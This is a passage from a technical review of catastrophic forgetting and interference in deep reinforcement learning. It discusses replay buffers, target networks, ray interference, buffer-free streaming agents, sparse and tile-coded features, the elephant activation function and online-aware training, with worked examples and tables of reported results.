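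The correlation does not prove that interference caused the drops. Liu and colleagues did not carefully control for exploration or the contents of the replay buffer, and they say their results point to other causes as well. Better evidence is that a training method they designed to reduce this measure of interference also made agents more stable.

On both tasks, agents with target networks had less interference and smaller drops in performance. Some of the reduction in interference may come from how Liu and colleagues measured it. For these agents, they compared each estimate with a target that stays fixed between refreshes, so they did not count the jump at each refresh. The smaller drops in performance are more convincing evidence that target networks help, because they come from the agents' play.

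*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* used the measure based on policy quality. It found that target networks reduced interference in a two-room environment but increased it in CartPole, one of the tasks on which Liu and colleagues found a reduction. The earlier experiments did not hold the policy fixed between updates of the target network, which may explain the disagreement. The benefit of target networks probably depends on the task and the rest of the algorithm. In the same paper, updates to a network's last layer caused significantly more interference than updates to its internal layers.

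A wrong value can have a TD error of zero, as in the damaged four-state chain. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if every value is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, the average TD error is only −0.1. They also prove that with this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

This makes squared TD errors a poor measure of the damage that Bellman backups spread. In the damaged chain, each backup that copied the damage to an earlier state lowered the average squared TD error, which fell from 0.113 to 0.063 over all these backups. Liu and colleagues' measure of interference would therefore be zero at every step, even though the average squared error of the values rose from 0.063 to 0.187.

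Averaging over the whole sample can also hide damage to one part of a game. An update that ruins the values in the first room counts as zero interference if it improves the values elsewhere by more. The matrices of Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem because they keep the segments separate.

### Do larger networks interfere more?

Bengio and colleagues found that larger networks had lower alignment when trained by TD but higher alignment when trained to classify. Liu and colleagues found that wider networks tended to have more interference and larger drops in performance. Alignment combines helpful and harmful effects, while Liu and colleagues measured only net harm, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

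Widening a network could reduce helpful generalisation faster than it reduces harmful interference. Suppose a typical update in a narrow network lowers the squared errors at some other states by 5 in total and raises them at others by 3, while in a wide network it lowers them by 1 and raises them by 2. The wide network's alignment would be lower, because its updates affect other states less, by a total of 3 instead of 8. But each update would increase the summed error at those states by 1, whereas in the narrow network it would decrease it by 2.

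This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Testing it would require applying both measures to the same agents, because the two studies also used different tasks and network types. The evidence from other measures is mixed. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* found that network size made little difference.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied much larger networks, with up to about 109 million weights, on simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk. They report that gradients interfered with each other more as ordinary networks grew, and that randomly removing a large share of the weights before training counteracted this. The largest networks also performed better with most of their weights removed. But removing weights also reduced plasticity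 loss and other problems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less interference.

### Forgetting when there is nothing new to learn

A learner should change its predictions when it receives new information, so a change in predictions is not always forgetting. To separate the two, *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a learner on its own predictions, which contain no new information. If this changes its predictions on average, the learner must have lost information it had before.

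For a classifier, the procedure has three steps:

1. Record the network's predictions on a set of held-out examples.
2. Make many copies of the network. Each copy draws random labels from its own predictions and trains on them for k steps.
3. Average the copies' predictions and measure how far they have moved from the original ones.

The result is the learner's "propensity to forget":

Γₖ = D(q ‖ qₖ*),

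where q is the original set of predictions, qₖ* is the average after k steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 70% chance of showing a cat. The copies will draw the label "cat" about 70% of the time, so their average prediction should stay at 70%. If it falls to 60%, Γₖ is about 0.02 with the usual choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

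Sanati and colleagues prove that the propensity to forget is always zero for an exact Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Its parameters may still change with every observation, so a change in parameters is not in itself forgetting. Neural networks trained by gradient descent did forget by this measure, even on small datasets that never changed, so forgetting doesn't require changing data. Changing data does make forgetting worse, since a classifier's forgetting rose sharply when it moved from one task to a second.

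This meaning of forgetting is much broader than the destruction of earlier learning, and some forgetting in this sense accompanied faster learning. In a regression task with 40 training examples, the researchers varied momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next. More momentum led to more forgetting, but training was most efficient at the fairly high setting of 0.9. On CIFAR10, the types of network that forgot most also classified images best.

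Forgetting did not necessarily cause the better results, since momentum and architecture affect learning in many other ways. Larger training batches made training more efficient while reducing forgetting. In the regression task, forgetting increased with network size until the number of weights roughly matched the complexity of the task, and then decreased. Studies that cover different ranges of network size could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its effect.

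Sanati and colleagues trained DQN on CartPole ten times. Forgetting rose and fell with the TD loss, which was low at first, increased as the agent learned, and later decreased. They interpret this as a sign that the agent uses forgetting to balance new knowledge against old. A simpler explanation is that larger TD errors produce larger DQN updates, which change the predictions more.

The measure may also count some of a DQN agent's ordinary learning as forgetting. A DQN agent has no model of its environment, so its copies collect real transitions and rewards during the test, and these may contain new information. The size of Γₖ also depends on the kind of prediction, so a higher score for DQN than for a classifier would not show that reinforcement learning forgets more.

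Sanati and colleagues also varied how fast the target network changes. Fast changes made forgetting less stable, while very slow changes kept forgetting steady but prevented the agent from learning. A moderate rate worked best, which broadly agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that target networks help.

To apply their measure to DQN, Sanati and colleagues convert the action values at each state into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between those values. If two actions have values of 5 and 4, the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. If interference lowers both values by 3, the probabilities stay the same, so the measure shows no forgetting, and the agent still prefers the right action in that state. But the state's value has fallen from 5 to 2. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the target for the state before it by 2.7, which may be enough to make the agent choose the wrong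 action in that earlier state.

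## Why does replaying old experience not cure the problem?

Replay is one of the most effective ways to reduce forgetting in supervised learning, but the agents that Fedus and colleagues studied showed interference despite their replay buffers. The suspected reason was feedback, in which what an agent learns affects the data it collects, and that data affects what it learns next. There is good evidence that this feedback exists, but also evidence that a large buffer prevents much of the forgetting.

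### Why replay works in supervised learning

*Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explains forgetting as a mismatch of objectives. A learner should reduce its average error over all the data, but each update reduces the error on one batch. The two objectives agree on average when the batches are random samples of all the data, but not when they come from one part of the data at a time. In the paper's example, a network learned the curve y = sin(πx), first from points with x between 0 and 1, then from points with x between 1 and 2. By the end, it fit the second half well but no longer fit the first.

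Mixing stored points from the first half into the later batches would remove the mismatch, because each stored point includes its correct answer. If later training pushes the output at x = 0.5 from 1 down to 0.3, replaying that point moves it back toward 1.

### A stored transition has no fixed answer

In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) store pairs of inputs and labels for supervised tasks, but transitions for value estimation. Each time the agent replays a transition, it recomputes the target using its current estimate for the next state. If interference has made that estimate wrong, replaying the transition spreads the error, as in the damaged four-state chain, even though the stored record is still accurate.

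Replay can repair this error if the buffer also covers what happens after the next state, and so on until a reward. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) show in *Endpoint Replay* what happens when it doesn't. They trained a Double DQN agent to play Pinball, in which it steers a ball around obstacles, and recorded 1,000 transitions of its play. They then trained new networks to estimate values from these data in several ways:

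- One network used the full dataset.
- Another started with the full dataset, then continued with about 100 isolated transitions, one from every ten steps.
- A third also started with the full dataset, then continued with about 100 ten-step transitions. Each one added up the rewards over ten steps and ended where the next began.
- A supervised network learned directly from the total rewards that followed each recorded state.

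The supervised network and the network trained on linked ten-step transitions both learned the correct values. The network trained on the full dataset learned them more slowly. With isolated transitions, the estimates diverged. The linked and isolated datasets were the same size and took their targets from the same states, so the difference came from whether the network also trained on those states. With isolated transitions, it never trained on them, so updates for other states changed their values and nothing corrected the errors. Panahi and colleagues call such targets "unanchored".

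If a classifier keeps only one in ten of its old examples, the labels on those examples are still correct, but an agent that keeps only one in ten of its old transitions may have no reliable training targets at all.

Storing ten steps of rewards makes training a little more like supervised learning. But when the policy is changing, the stored rewards come from an older and usually worse policy, so they tend to make the target too low. Panahi and colleagues compensate by giving errors more weight when the estimated value is below the target than when it is above. Their full method combines linked transitions with a small buffer of recent ones. It matched a standard large buffer in Pinball and twelve Atari games with 10 to 50 times less storage.

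### What the agent actually rehearses

Even when a replay buffer contains every part of a game, the agent may not train on every part equally. Rainbow uses prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large TD errors more often. In an appendix, Fedus and colleagues recorded how often the agent trained on each of the first five score segments of *Montezuma's Revenge*. At first it trained almost entirely on the opening segment, because it had found no others. It then trained on all five for a period, before nearly every sample came from the last. After longer training, the samples swung back and forth between segments.

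This is much closer to a sequence of tasks than to the shuffled data that protect a classifier. One likely cause of the swings is that priorities go out of date. Prioritized replay stores the last TD error it computed for each transition (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023, *Map-based experience replay*). If training on a new room damages the values in an old one, the old transitions keep their low priority until the algorithm draws them again. It then computes large errors for them and goes back to sampling the old room more often. Fedus and colleagues did not test this explanation.

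Prioritisation can't be the whole problem, because plain DQN samples its buffer uniformly and its Memento copies also improved in most games. Fedus and colleagues point out that the mix of experience in uniform samples can shift too, since an agent may spend a long time exploring the newest part of the game. Suppose it crosses the familiar rooms in 300 steps and then explores a new one for 2,700. Once such episodes fill the buffer, an average of 90% of each batch will come from the new room.

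The policy also determines whether later rooms appear in the data. If an agent gets through each of the first three rooms 90% of the time, it reaches the fourth in 73% of episodes. If interference cuts its success in the first room to 10%, it reaches the fourth in only 8%. As new experience replaces the old, the buffer loses most of its data about the fourth room, although nothing about that room has changed. The agent may then forget how to play it.

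This loop protects the early rooms, because every episode begins there and an agent that fails there collects plenty of data about its failure. The loop therefore doesn't easily explain the Memento results, which require damage to earlier play. The sampling record fits them better, because the agent sometimes hardly trained on the early segments even though it passed through them in every episode.

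A direct test would leave the buffer as it is but sample equally from every segment. If Rainbow-CTS then scored above its plateau of 6,600 points, unbalanced sampling probably caused the plateau. If it didn't, the cause is more likely to be the changing targets or a conflict between segments that balanced data can't resolve.

### Losing skills before they are needed

The loop is easiest to see when an agent begins with skills for a part of the game that it can't yet reach. Wołczyk and colleagues studied this in *NetHack*, a game set in a dungeon with many levels and a new layout each game. They started with a network trained to imitate AutoAscend, a strong rule-based program, on 115 billion steps of its play. The network scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so further training with a version of PPO gave it little experience of the deeper ones.

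Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse, and it did not recover. Kickstarting worked best. It penalises the agent for departing from its original policy in the states it currently visits, and it raised the score to over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network in that setting. Behavioural cloning, which applies a similar penalty on stored states, also beat the previous best, while elastic weight consolidation did poorly.

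The two penalties gave different results when the researchers started the agent directly in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Kickstarting did not preserve this skill well, because early in fine-tuning the agent never reached the puzzle and so never rehearsed it. Behavioural cloning used stored states from the expert's play, which included the puzzle. However, the puzzle gives no immediate reward, so the agent had some reason to abandon it. Wołczyk and colleagues regard distinguishing useful from harmful forgetting as an open problem.

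Kickstarting failed completely in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although behavioural cloning had preserved the agent's skill in Room 7. Kickstarting made the agent copy the old policy in the early rooms, but that policy had learned only the later ones.

Neither of these agents had a replay buffer, but a simulated robot arm in the same study did. It learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that replays past transitions. The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. It began with a policy that could do only the last two tasks. The new buffer filled with failed attempts at the first two, and after 100,000 steps the robot's success rate at the final stage was zero. The network still gave high probability to some of the right actions there, but this was not enough to complete the stage. Overall, fine-tuning was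 hardly better than starting from random weights.

Keeping transitions from the old training in the buffer helped considerably. Behavioural cloning helped more, and the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. It is also a form of replay, but it pairs each stored state with a fixed target, which is what the old policy would do in that state. We would expect this to work better if changing targets weaken ordinary replay, although the two methods differ in other ways too. Wołczyk and colleagues warn, however, that preserving a poor policy can prevent an agent from improving.

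### Ray interference

On-policy agents face the same loop in a purer form, because they train only on data from their current policy. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse it in a problem simple enough for them to calculate exactly how learning proceeds. The problem has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns the same in situation 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. There are no later states, so learning involves no Bellman backups.

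Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the agent chooses correctly in each situation. Its policy has a separate weight for each situation and one shared weight that favours one action over the other everywhere. The shared weight makes the two goals conflict, and the cosine similarity between their gradients is always −½. With a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), the probabilities change at the rates

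dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab,

dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

A supervised learner with the same weights, which sees the correct action every time, has the same conflict between gradients. Its rates are

dJ₁/dt = a[2(1 − J₁) − (1 − J₂)],

dJ₂/dt = b[2(1 − J₂) − (1 − J₁)].

The table compares them at two points.

| J₁, J₂ | Change in J₁, reinforcement | Change in J₂, reinforcement | Change in J₁, supervised | Change in J₂, supervised |
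|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 | −0.0063 | +0.1025 | +0.1170 | +0.0250 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | +0.0195 | −0.0096 |

At the first point, the reinforcement learner improves in the situation it already handles better and gets worse in the other, while the supervised learner improves in both. By the second point, the reinforcement learner has mastered situation 2 but almost never chooses correctly in situation 1, so it rarely receives the reward that would teach it to. The supervised learner improves about 200 times faster there, though it temporarily loses a little of what it knew about situation 2.

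Schaul and colleagues prove that the supervised learner never hits a plateau in this problem. In their simulations, which began with poor policies, a fifth of the reinforcement learner's on-policy runs hit a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less on the same scale. The plateaus vanished when the agent had separate parameters for each situation or collected its data by acting at random. With eight situations, agents tended to learn them one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

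This comparison supports Fedus and colleagues more directly than their own experiments do, because only the source of the data differs between the two kinds of learning, while the amount of conflict stays the same. However, it concerns slow learning more than the loss of an established skill, and real games are far more complicated. It also suggests that replay should help, since old data weaken the link between current performance and what the agent can learn next. Schaul and colleagues make this point about off-policy learning in general.

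### How much a large buffer protects

Replay does prevent a lot of forgetting. Lan and colleagues trained DQN on Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and tracked its highest-valued action in one randomly chosen state. With a buffer of 10,000 transitions, the agent mostly retained the best action once it had learned it, but with a buffer of 32 it repeatedly forgot and relearned it. They conclude that forgetting within single tasks has received little attention because large buffers have "masked" it.

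They also found that much of this protection doesn't require stored experience. Their method, MeDQN, generates random states within the range the agent has seen and penalises the network when its values for those states differ from the target network's. It performed as well as DQN or better with a buffer at least ten times smaller. Some changes to a network's activation functions also reduce its dependence on a large buffer. Panahi and colleagues point out that random states may be impossible, and in their tests MeDQN performed worse than linked transitions.

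The clearest success for replay comes from the parking experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Three agents learned to park in spaces at four angles, one after another, with 500,000 training steps per angle. PPO and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of its environment, lost the first skill soon after training moved to the second angle. SAC, which replays transitions from a buffer of one million, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then, new data had replaced half of the 500,000 transitions from the first task.

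SAC thus kept the old skill for about 750,000 steps after it stopped practising it, even though it recomputed its targets from its own estimates throughout. Changing targets alone are not enough to make replay fail when the buffer covers a task well. But the researchers decided when each task began, so a failure at one angle could not stop the agent from collecting data on another. The tasks were also separate, so values from one were not used as targets in the next. Within a single game, failing at one part can stop the agent from collecting data on another, and values from one part are used as targets for another.

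When the researchers chose the task at random for each episode, all three agents learned the four tasks about as well as agents trained on one task alone. They had enough capacity but lacked mixed data when they learned the tasks in sequence. Elastic weight consolidation was a poor substitute for mixed data. PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.90 by the end of training without elastic weight consolidation, and by 0.76 with its best settings.

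A buffer can also be much smaller if it avoids repetition. Hafez and colleagues merged similar states into the nodes of a graph and replayed transitions along its edges. On four simulated robot tasks, this used 40–80% less memory and performed comparably. Like the results with linked transitions, this suggests that coverage matters more than the number of transitions.

Replay can also help on-policy algorithms, although it suits them less naturally because stored data come from outdated policies. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds replay of successful attempts to GRPO, an algorithm that trains language models on their own answers. In its examples, models better retained problems they had already solved or reached a high success rate sooner. Some scores rose by more than 25 percentage points, while a few fell slightly.

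### Learning without a buffer

If replay were the only thing limiting forgetting, an agent without it should fail, and until recently most did. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) cut the buffers of DQN, SAC and PPO to a single transition and tested them on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, typical performance was close to random. It generally improved with larger buffers, though not always steadily.

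A set of changes called Stream-X made buffer-free learning work. It rescales observations and rewards, normalises the signals inside the network, and limits how far any weight can move in one update. It also uses eligibility traces, which let each new TD error adjust the values of recently visited states as well as the current one. With one group of settings for each algorithm, Stream-X often performed about as well as agents with buffers.

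Replay is therefore not necessary for learning to play an Atari game. The result also suggests that agents with tiny buffers fail partly because individual updates are erratic, not only because the agents forget. The two problems overlap, since a large, badly scaled update can damage value estimates for other states. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that limiting each update may reduce interference, but they did not measure interference.

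Replaying old data can even hurt learning when the environment changes. Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. SAC, with a buffer of one million transitions, learned to walk at the first friction level, but its performance collapsed after the first switch and never properly recovered. Outdated data may have caused the initial collapse, but a million steps later the buffer held only new data, so something else must have kept performance low. Smaller buffers helped in some periods but did not solve the problem. In a single game, old transitions remain accurate, so the problem of outdated data does not arise in the same way.

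The buffer-free agent, Stream-AC, regained or exceeded its earlier performance each time a floor returned. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether it remembered how to walk on that floor or relearned it quickly. The same doubt applies to buffer-free agents that do well at Atari.

Learning without a buffer also requires more experience. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call such agents "notoriously sample-inefficient" because each transition contributes to only one update. They improved on earlier buffer-free methods by also training the network to predict its own future representations. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses step sizes by how much they change the network's output, not its weights. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) still trains the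 policy for harder robot tasks, such as four-legged walking, with batches in simulation first and removes the buffer only when the robot has to adapt.

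## Can a network be changed in one place without being disturbed elsewhere?

Replay protects old predictions by keeping old data in the training batches. Another approach is to change the network itself so that training on one state barely changes the values of dissimilar states. An update at state u changes the value at state v by αδ(u)K(v, u), so the gradient kernel K(v, u) must be close to zero whenever u and v are dissimilar. K(u, u) must stay well above zero, or the network could not correct its error at u. Such a network would need no task labels.

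### Tile coding and sparse features

In tile coding, the designer builds this property in by hand, laying several grids over the state space, each shifted slightly from the others. Every state falls into one tile of each grid, and its value is the sum of those tiles' weights. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Sutton used five 5-by-5 grids for Puddle World, a task in which the agent crosses a square while avoiding puddles. This gives 125 weights, and each state uses five of them.

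The value estimate is linear:

V(s) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s),

where φᵢ(s) is 1 if s lies in tile i and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to the weights is just the list of features, so

K(v, u) = Σᵢ φᵢ(v)φᵢ(u),

which is the number of tiles the two states share. If an update raises V(u) by 1, it raises the value of a state that shares three of the five tiles by 0.6, and leaves a state that shares none unchanged.

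The same argument applies to any fixed features, provided only a few are active at a time. If each state activates 10 features out of 1,000 at random, two states share 0.1 of a feature on average. If each activates 300, they share 90. Sparse features are therefore enough to keep most updates local for a linear learner.

Boyan and Moore reported that learners with mostly "global" approximators, in which an update can affect the whole state space, failed on several simple control tasks. Sutton got good results on all of those tasks and on the harder Acrobot. But his agents learned while acting, whereas Boyan and Moore's learned offline from a model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of his features.

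The main drawback is the number of tiles. One grid with six intervals in each of Acrobot's four dimensions has 1,296 tiles, and every further dimension multiplies that by six. Sutton let some grids ignore some of the dimensions and also mentioned hashing, which makes many tiles share a smaller set of weights, but a full grid over thousands of pixels is still infeasible.

Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to produce sparse features instead. They penalised any hidden unit whose average activation b exceeded a limit β by

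log(b/β) + β/b − 1,

and left units below the limit alone. With β = 0.1, a unit that averages 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 0.19. After training the network on a batch of recorded play, they froze its features. A simple TD learner called Sarsa then adjusted only the last layer, one transition at a time.

The sparse features worked well on all four tasks tested, while features from an ordinary network did poorly on all of them. In Catcher, a game of catching falling objects, the agent with ordinary features learned nothing. The researchers picked five states spread across Puddle World and counted how many of the 256 hidden units each pair of states had in common. Pairs shared an average of 8.8 units in the sparse network and 54.0 in the ordinary one. With the ordinary features, the value estimates for the five states also tended to fall together, as expected if each update spread too far.

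Both networks learned from the same kind of data, and both could represent a good policy, so this is strong evidence that sparse features make step-by-step learning easier. Other common regularisation methods did not work consistently. But the features stayed frozen while the agent learned, whereas a deep agent normally has to learn its features at the same time.

### Putting tiles into a neural network

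Most hidden units in modern networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU in the first layer is active over half of the input space, so it can respond to states that are far apart. In *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) tile coded the state before passing it to the network, which lets a unit respond to just a small region of the state space.

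Ghiassian and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car and Acrobot with five learners, from plain gradient descent to one with replay, a target network and the Adam optimiser. In most cases the agents learned faster, and they were less sensitive to the step size. The average overlap between gradients, measured as the kernel divided by the lengths of the two gradients, also fell. They measured overlap only while the network evaluated a fixed policy, so they call the link between lower overlap and better control "suggestive". They leave open how well the method would work with high-dimensional inputs.

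In *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, Pan, Banman and White (2019) moved the tiles inside the network, where the number of input dimensions matters less. Their activation function turns each hidden unit's single number into a list of numbers, one per bin. With four bins covering 0 to 1, an input of 0.3 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Hard bins have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the layers before them could not learn. The "fuzzy" version fixes this by letting nearby bins respond partially. With a fuzziness of one bin width, the same input becomes (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0).

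With this function in its last hidden layer, DQN learned faster and more steadily on three of four simple control tasks, and on the fourth after the researchers adjusted the range of the bins. This version usually did better without a target network, whereas ordinary DQN generally failed without one. Enlarging ordinary DQN's last layer to the same size did not produce the same benefit.

Local features probably reduce the need for a target network because each update changes its target less. If a state and its successor share four of five tiles and γ = 0.99, an update shrinks the error by 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04 units, compared with 5 if they share no tiles.

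### Why sparse outputs may not be enough

When the features are also learning, an update can reach other states by a second route. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, Lan, Vasan and Mahmood analyse a network with one hidden layer. Let zᵢ(s) be the input to hidden unit i in state s, σ the activation function, σ′ its slope, and wᵢ the unit's output weight. The kernel is

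K(v, u) = Σᵢ σ(zᵢ(v))σ(zᵢ(u)) + (v·u + 1) Σᵢ wᵢ²σ′(zᵢ(v))σ′(zᵢ(u)),

where v·u is the inner product of the two states' input vectors. (The published lemma takes the output weights outside the second sum, which is not valid in general, but the argument does not depend on it.) The first sum comes from changes to the output weights and is the same as for a linear learner. The second comes from changes to the hidden layer.

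Sparse outputs make the first sum small, but not necessarily the second. For example, if a tanh unit receives an input of 0 in one state and 1 in another, its outputs are 0 and 0.76 and its slopes are 1 and 0.42. The unit therefore adds nothing to the first sum but still contributes to the second.

This objection is weaker for ReLUs, because a ReLU that is off has zero slope as well as zero output. But a ReLU with an output of 0.01 has the same slope as one with an output of 10. A penalty that makes activations small without switching the units off would leave the second route open.

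Lan, Vasan and Mahmood propose a bell-shaped function whose output and slope both vanish away from the centre:

elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ).

Here h is the height, a the width, and d the steepness of the sides. With h = 1, a = 0.2 and d = 4, the output is 1 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 0.2, and about 0.002 at x = 1, where the slope has a magnitude of about 0.006. The name refers to the saying that elephants never forget.

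They prove that in the limit of infinite d, the kernel is exactly zero for any two states whose inputs to every hidden unit differ by more than 2a. But the activation function in that limit is a flat-topped block with no slope, so the hidden layer could not learn. The experiments use d = 4 or 8, where the guarantee holds only approximately.

### Testing the elephant function

A supervised test shows the effect most clearly. The network had to learn y = sin(πx) from 200 points with x between 0 and 2, presented in order of increasing x. It trained on each point as it arrived and never saw it again. The final score was the mean squared error over the whole curve.

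| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.473 |
| Sigmoid | 0.458 |
| ELU | 0.452 |
| Tanh | 0.446 |
| Sparse features, trained with the penalty of Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues | 0.406 |
| Elephant | 0.008 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.5, so the other networks did little better than one that had learned nothing. In another test, the researchers took a ReLU network and an elephant network that already fitted the curve and changed the correct answer at one point. Both learned the new answer, but the ReLU network's predictions changed along the whole curve, while the elephant network's changed mainly near that point.

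The team then trained DQN on Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter with replay buffers of 32 to 10,000 transitions. With smaller buffers, performance stayed high on all four tasks when the network used the elephant function, but fell substantially with the five other activation functions tested, including fuzzy tiling. This is what one would expect from a network that forgets less, if large buffers mask forgetting.

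However, the networks in this comparison differed in more than their activation function. The elephant networks normalised the inputs to the elephant units, learned the width and height of the function during training, and started with bias weights spread over a range. Normalisation is also one of the changes that make buffer-free learning work in Stream-X, so it could account for some of the robustness. The sine test better isolates the effect of the activation function, because it used neither normalisation nor a learned width and height.

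On ten Atari games, the researchers kept the usual buffer of a million transitions and replaced only the activation function of the last hidden layer. The table gives final scores after 50 million frames, averaged over five runs.

| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, elephant | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| *Battlezone* | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
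| *Bowling* | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| *Double Dunk* | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| *Frostbite* | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| *Name This Game* | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
| *Phoenix* | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| *Qbert* | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| *River Raid* | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

DQN scored higher with the elephant function in eight games, often by a wide margin. Rainbow scored higher with it in only five, and several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

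Gradients at different states overlapped very little in the elephant networks, as intended, but the higher scores may not have come from reduced forgetting. The largest gain with Rainbow was in *Phoenix*, where Nikishin and colleagues had doubled a stalled agent's score by giving it new layers. The elephant function may have helped there by keeping the network trainable.

Sparse outputs did not reliably help either. Fuzzy tiling scored below ReLU in eight of the ten games with DQN and in nine with Rainbow. But Lan, Vasan and Mahmood used fuzzy tiling's default bin range, and Pan, Banman and White had already found that a badly chosen range hurts performance.

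Results also depend on the elephant function's width. In tests with DQN, a width of about 0.1 worked best in *Battlezone* and about 1.2 in *Qbert*. The larger width in *Qbert* fits the error matrices of Fedus and colleagues, in which training on one segment of that game mostly reduced the errors in others. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood have no principled way to choose the width in advance. They also found that with SAC on simulated robot tasks, the elephant function mostly performed about as well as ReLU.

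The elephant function also helps in supervised learning. When a network learned the MNIST digits two at a time, in a single pass and without task boundaries, replacing ReLU with the elephant function raised its final accuracy from 62% to 80%. The network had 10,000 hidden units; with 1,000, the gain was much smaller. Local updates therefore address forgetting in general, not a difficulty specific to reinforcement learning.

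### Training a network to withstand later updates

Liu and colleagues, who developed the interference measure based on squared TD errors, took a different approach. Their "online-aware" training leaves the architecture alone and looks for weights from which further training does little harm. The objective is

J(θ) = E[L(Uⁿ(θ))],

where Uⁿ(θ) are the weights after n further updates and L is the average squared TD error on stored transitions. Ordinary training asks for low errors now, while this objective asks for low errors after the next n updates.

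At each step of play, the algorithm does the following:

1. Store the new transition in the replay buffer and copy the current weights θ.
2. Make n ordinary updates to the copy, each on a random batch from the buffer, to reach weights θₙ. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 updates.
3. Change the real weights. One version measures the squared TD errors after the simulated updates and works out how the starting weights should change to lower them. A cheaper version, called Reptile, moves the real weights part of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + α(θₙ − θ).

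Liu and colleagues mainly tested Reptile, because it consistently did better. It is less obvious why Reptile should reduce interference. Suppose the copy makes two updates with step size η, on batches whose loss gradients are g₁ and g₂. The second gradient is computed after the first update has already moved the weights, so the total movement is approximately

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁,

where H₂ describes how g₂ changes with the weights. The first part is ordinary training. Averaged over both orders of the batches, the second part moves the weights in the direction that increases g₁·g₂, the gradient alignment between the batches. This derivation assumes fixed targets, so with moving targets it holds only loosely.

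The experiments used Deep Q-iteration, the version of DQN that keeps its policy fixed for a while, on CartPole and Acrobot. Without a target network, online-aware training greatly reduced interference and drops in performance on both tasks, and raised returns. On Acrobot, it turned an agent that mostly failed into one that learned reasonably well.

Two simpler alternatives worked much less well. One used batches 10 to 40 times larger, so that each update took more of the agent's experience into account, but in two cases this increased interference. The other added a term to the loss that directly rewarded gradient alignment. Alignment predicts only the effect of one very small update, whereas the simulated updates show the effect of several real ones. Another problem is that the alignment term includes the TD errors, so it can grow when the errors grow.

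With a target network, there was less interference to remove, and online-aware training helped noticeably in CartPole but only slightly in Acrobot. Larger batches helped more than online-aware training in Acrobot but made performance worse in CartPole.

Some of the benefit may come from extra training. If α = 1 in the Reptile step, the algorithm makes n ordinary updates for every step of play, while the agents it was compared with made one. The agent with larger batches controls for the amount of data but not for the number of successive updates. An agent that made 5 to 20 ordinary updates per step would have been a useful comparison.

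### The cost of locality

An update that does not spread to other states cannot teach the network anything about them. In the extreme case, where K(v, u) is zero for every pair of different states, the network behaves like a table and has to learn each state separately. In a grid of 400 squares, a table needs at least 400 visits to give every square a value, whereas one update to a tile covering 16 squares changes all 16 values.

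Pan, Banman and White found signs of this drawback in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. With very narrow bins, different states shared few features, but the agent performed poorly, probably because it generalised too little. Another reason may be that the narrow bins covered only −0.01 to 0.01, and inputs outside that range give no gradient to learn from. The agent also did worse when the bins were too wide and different states shared many features.

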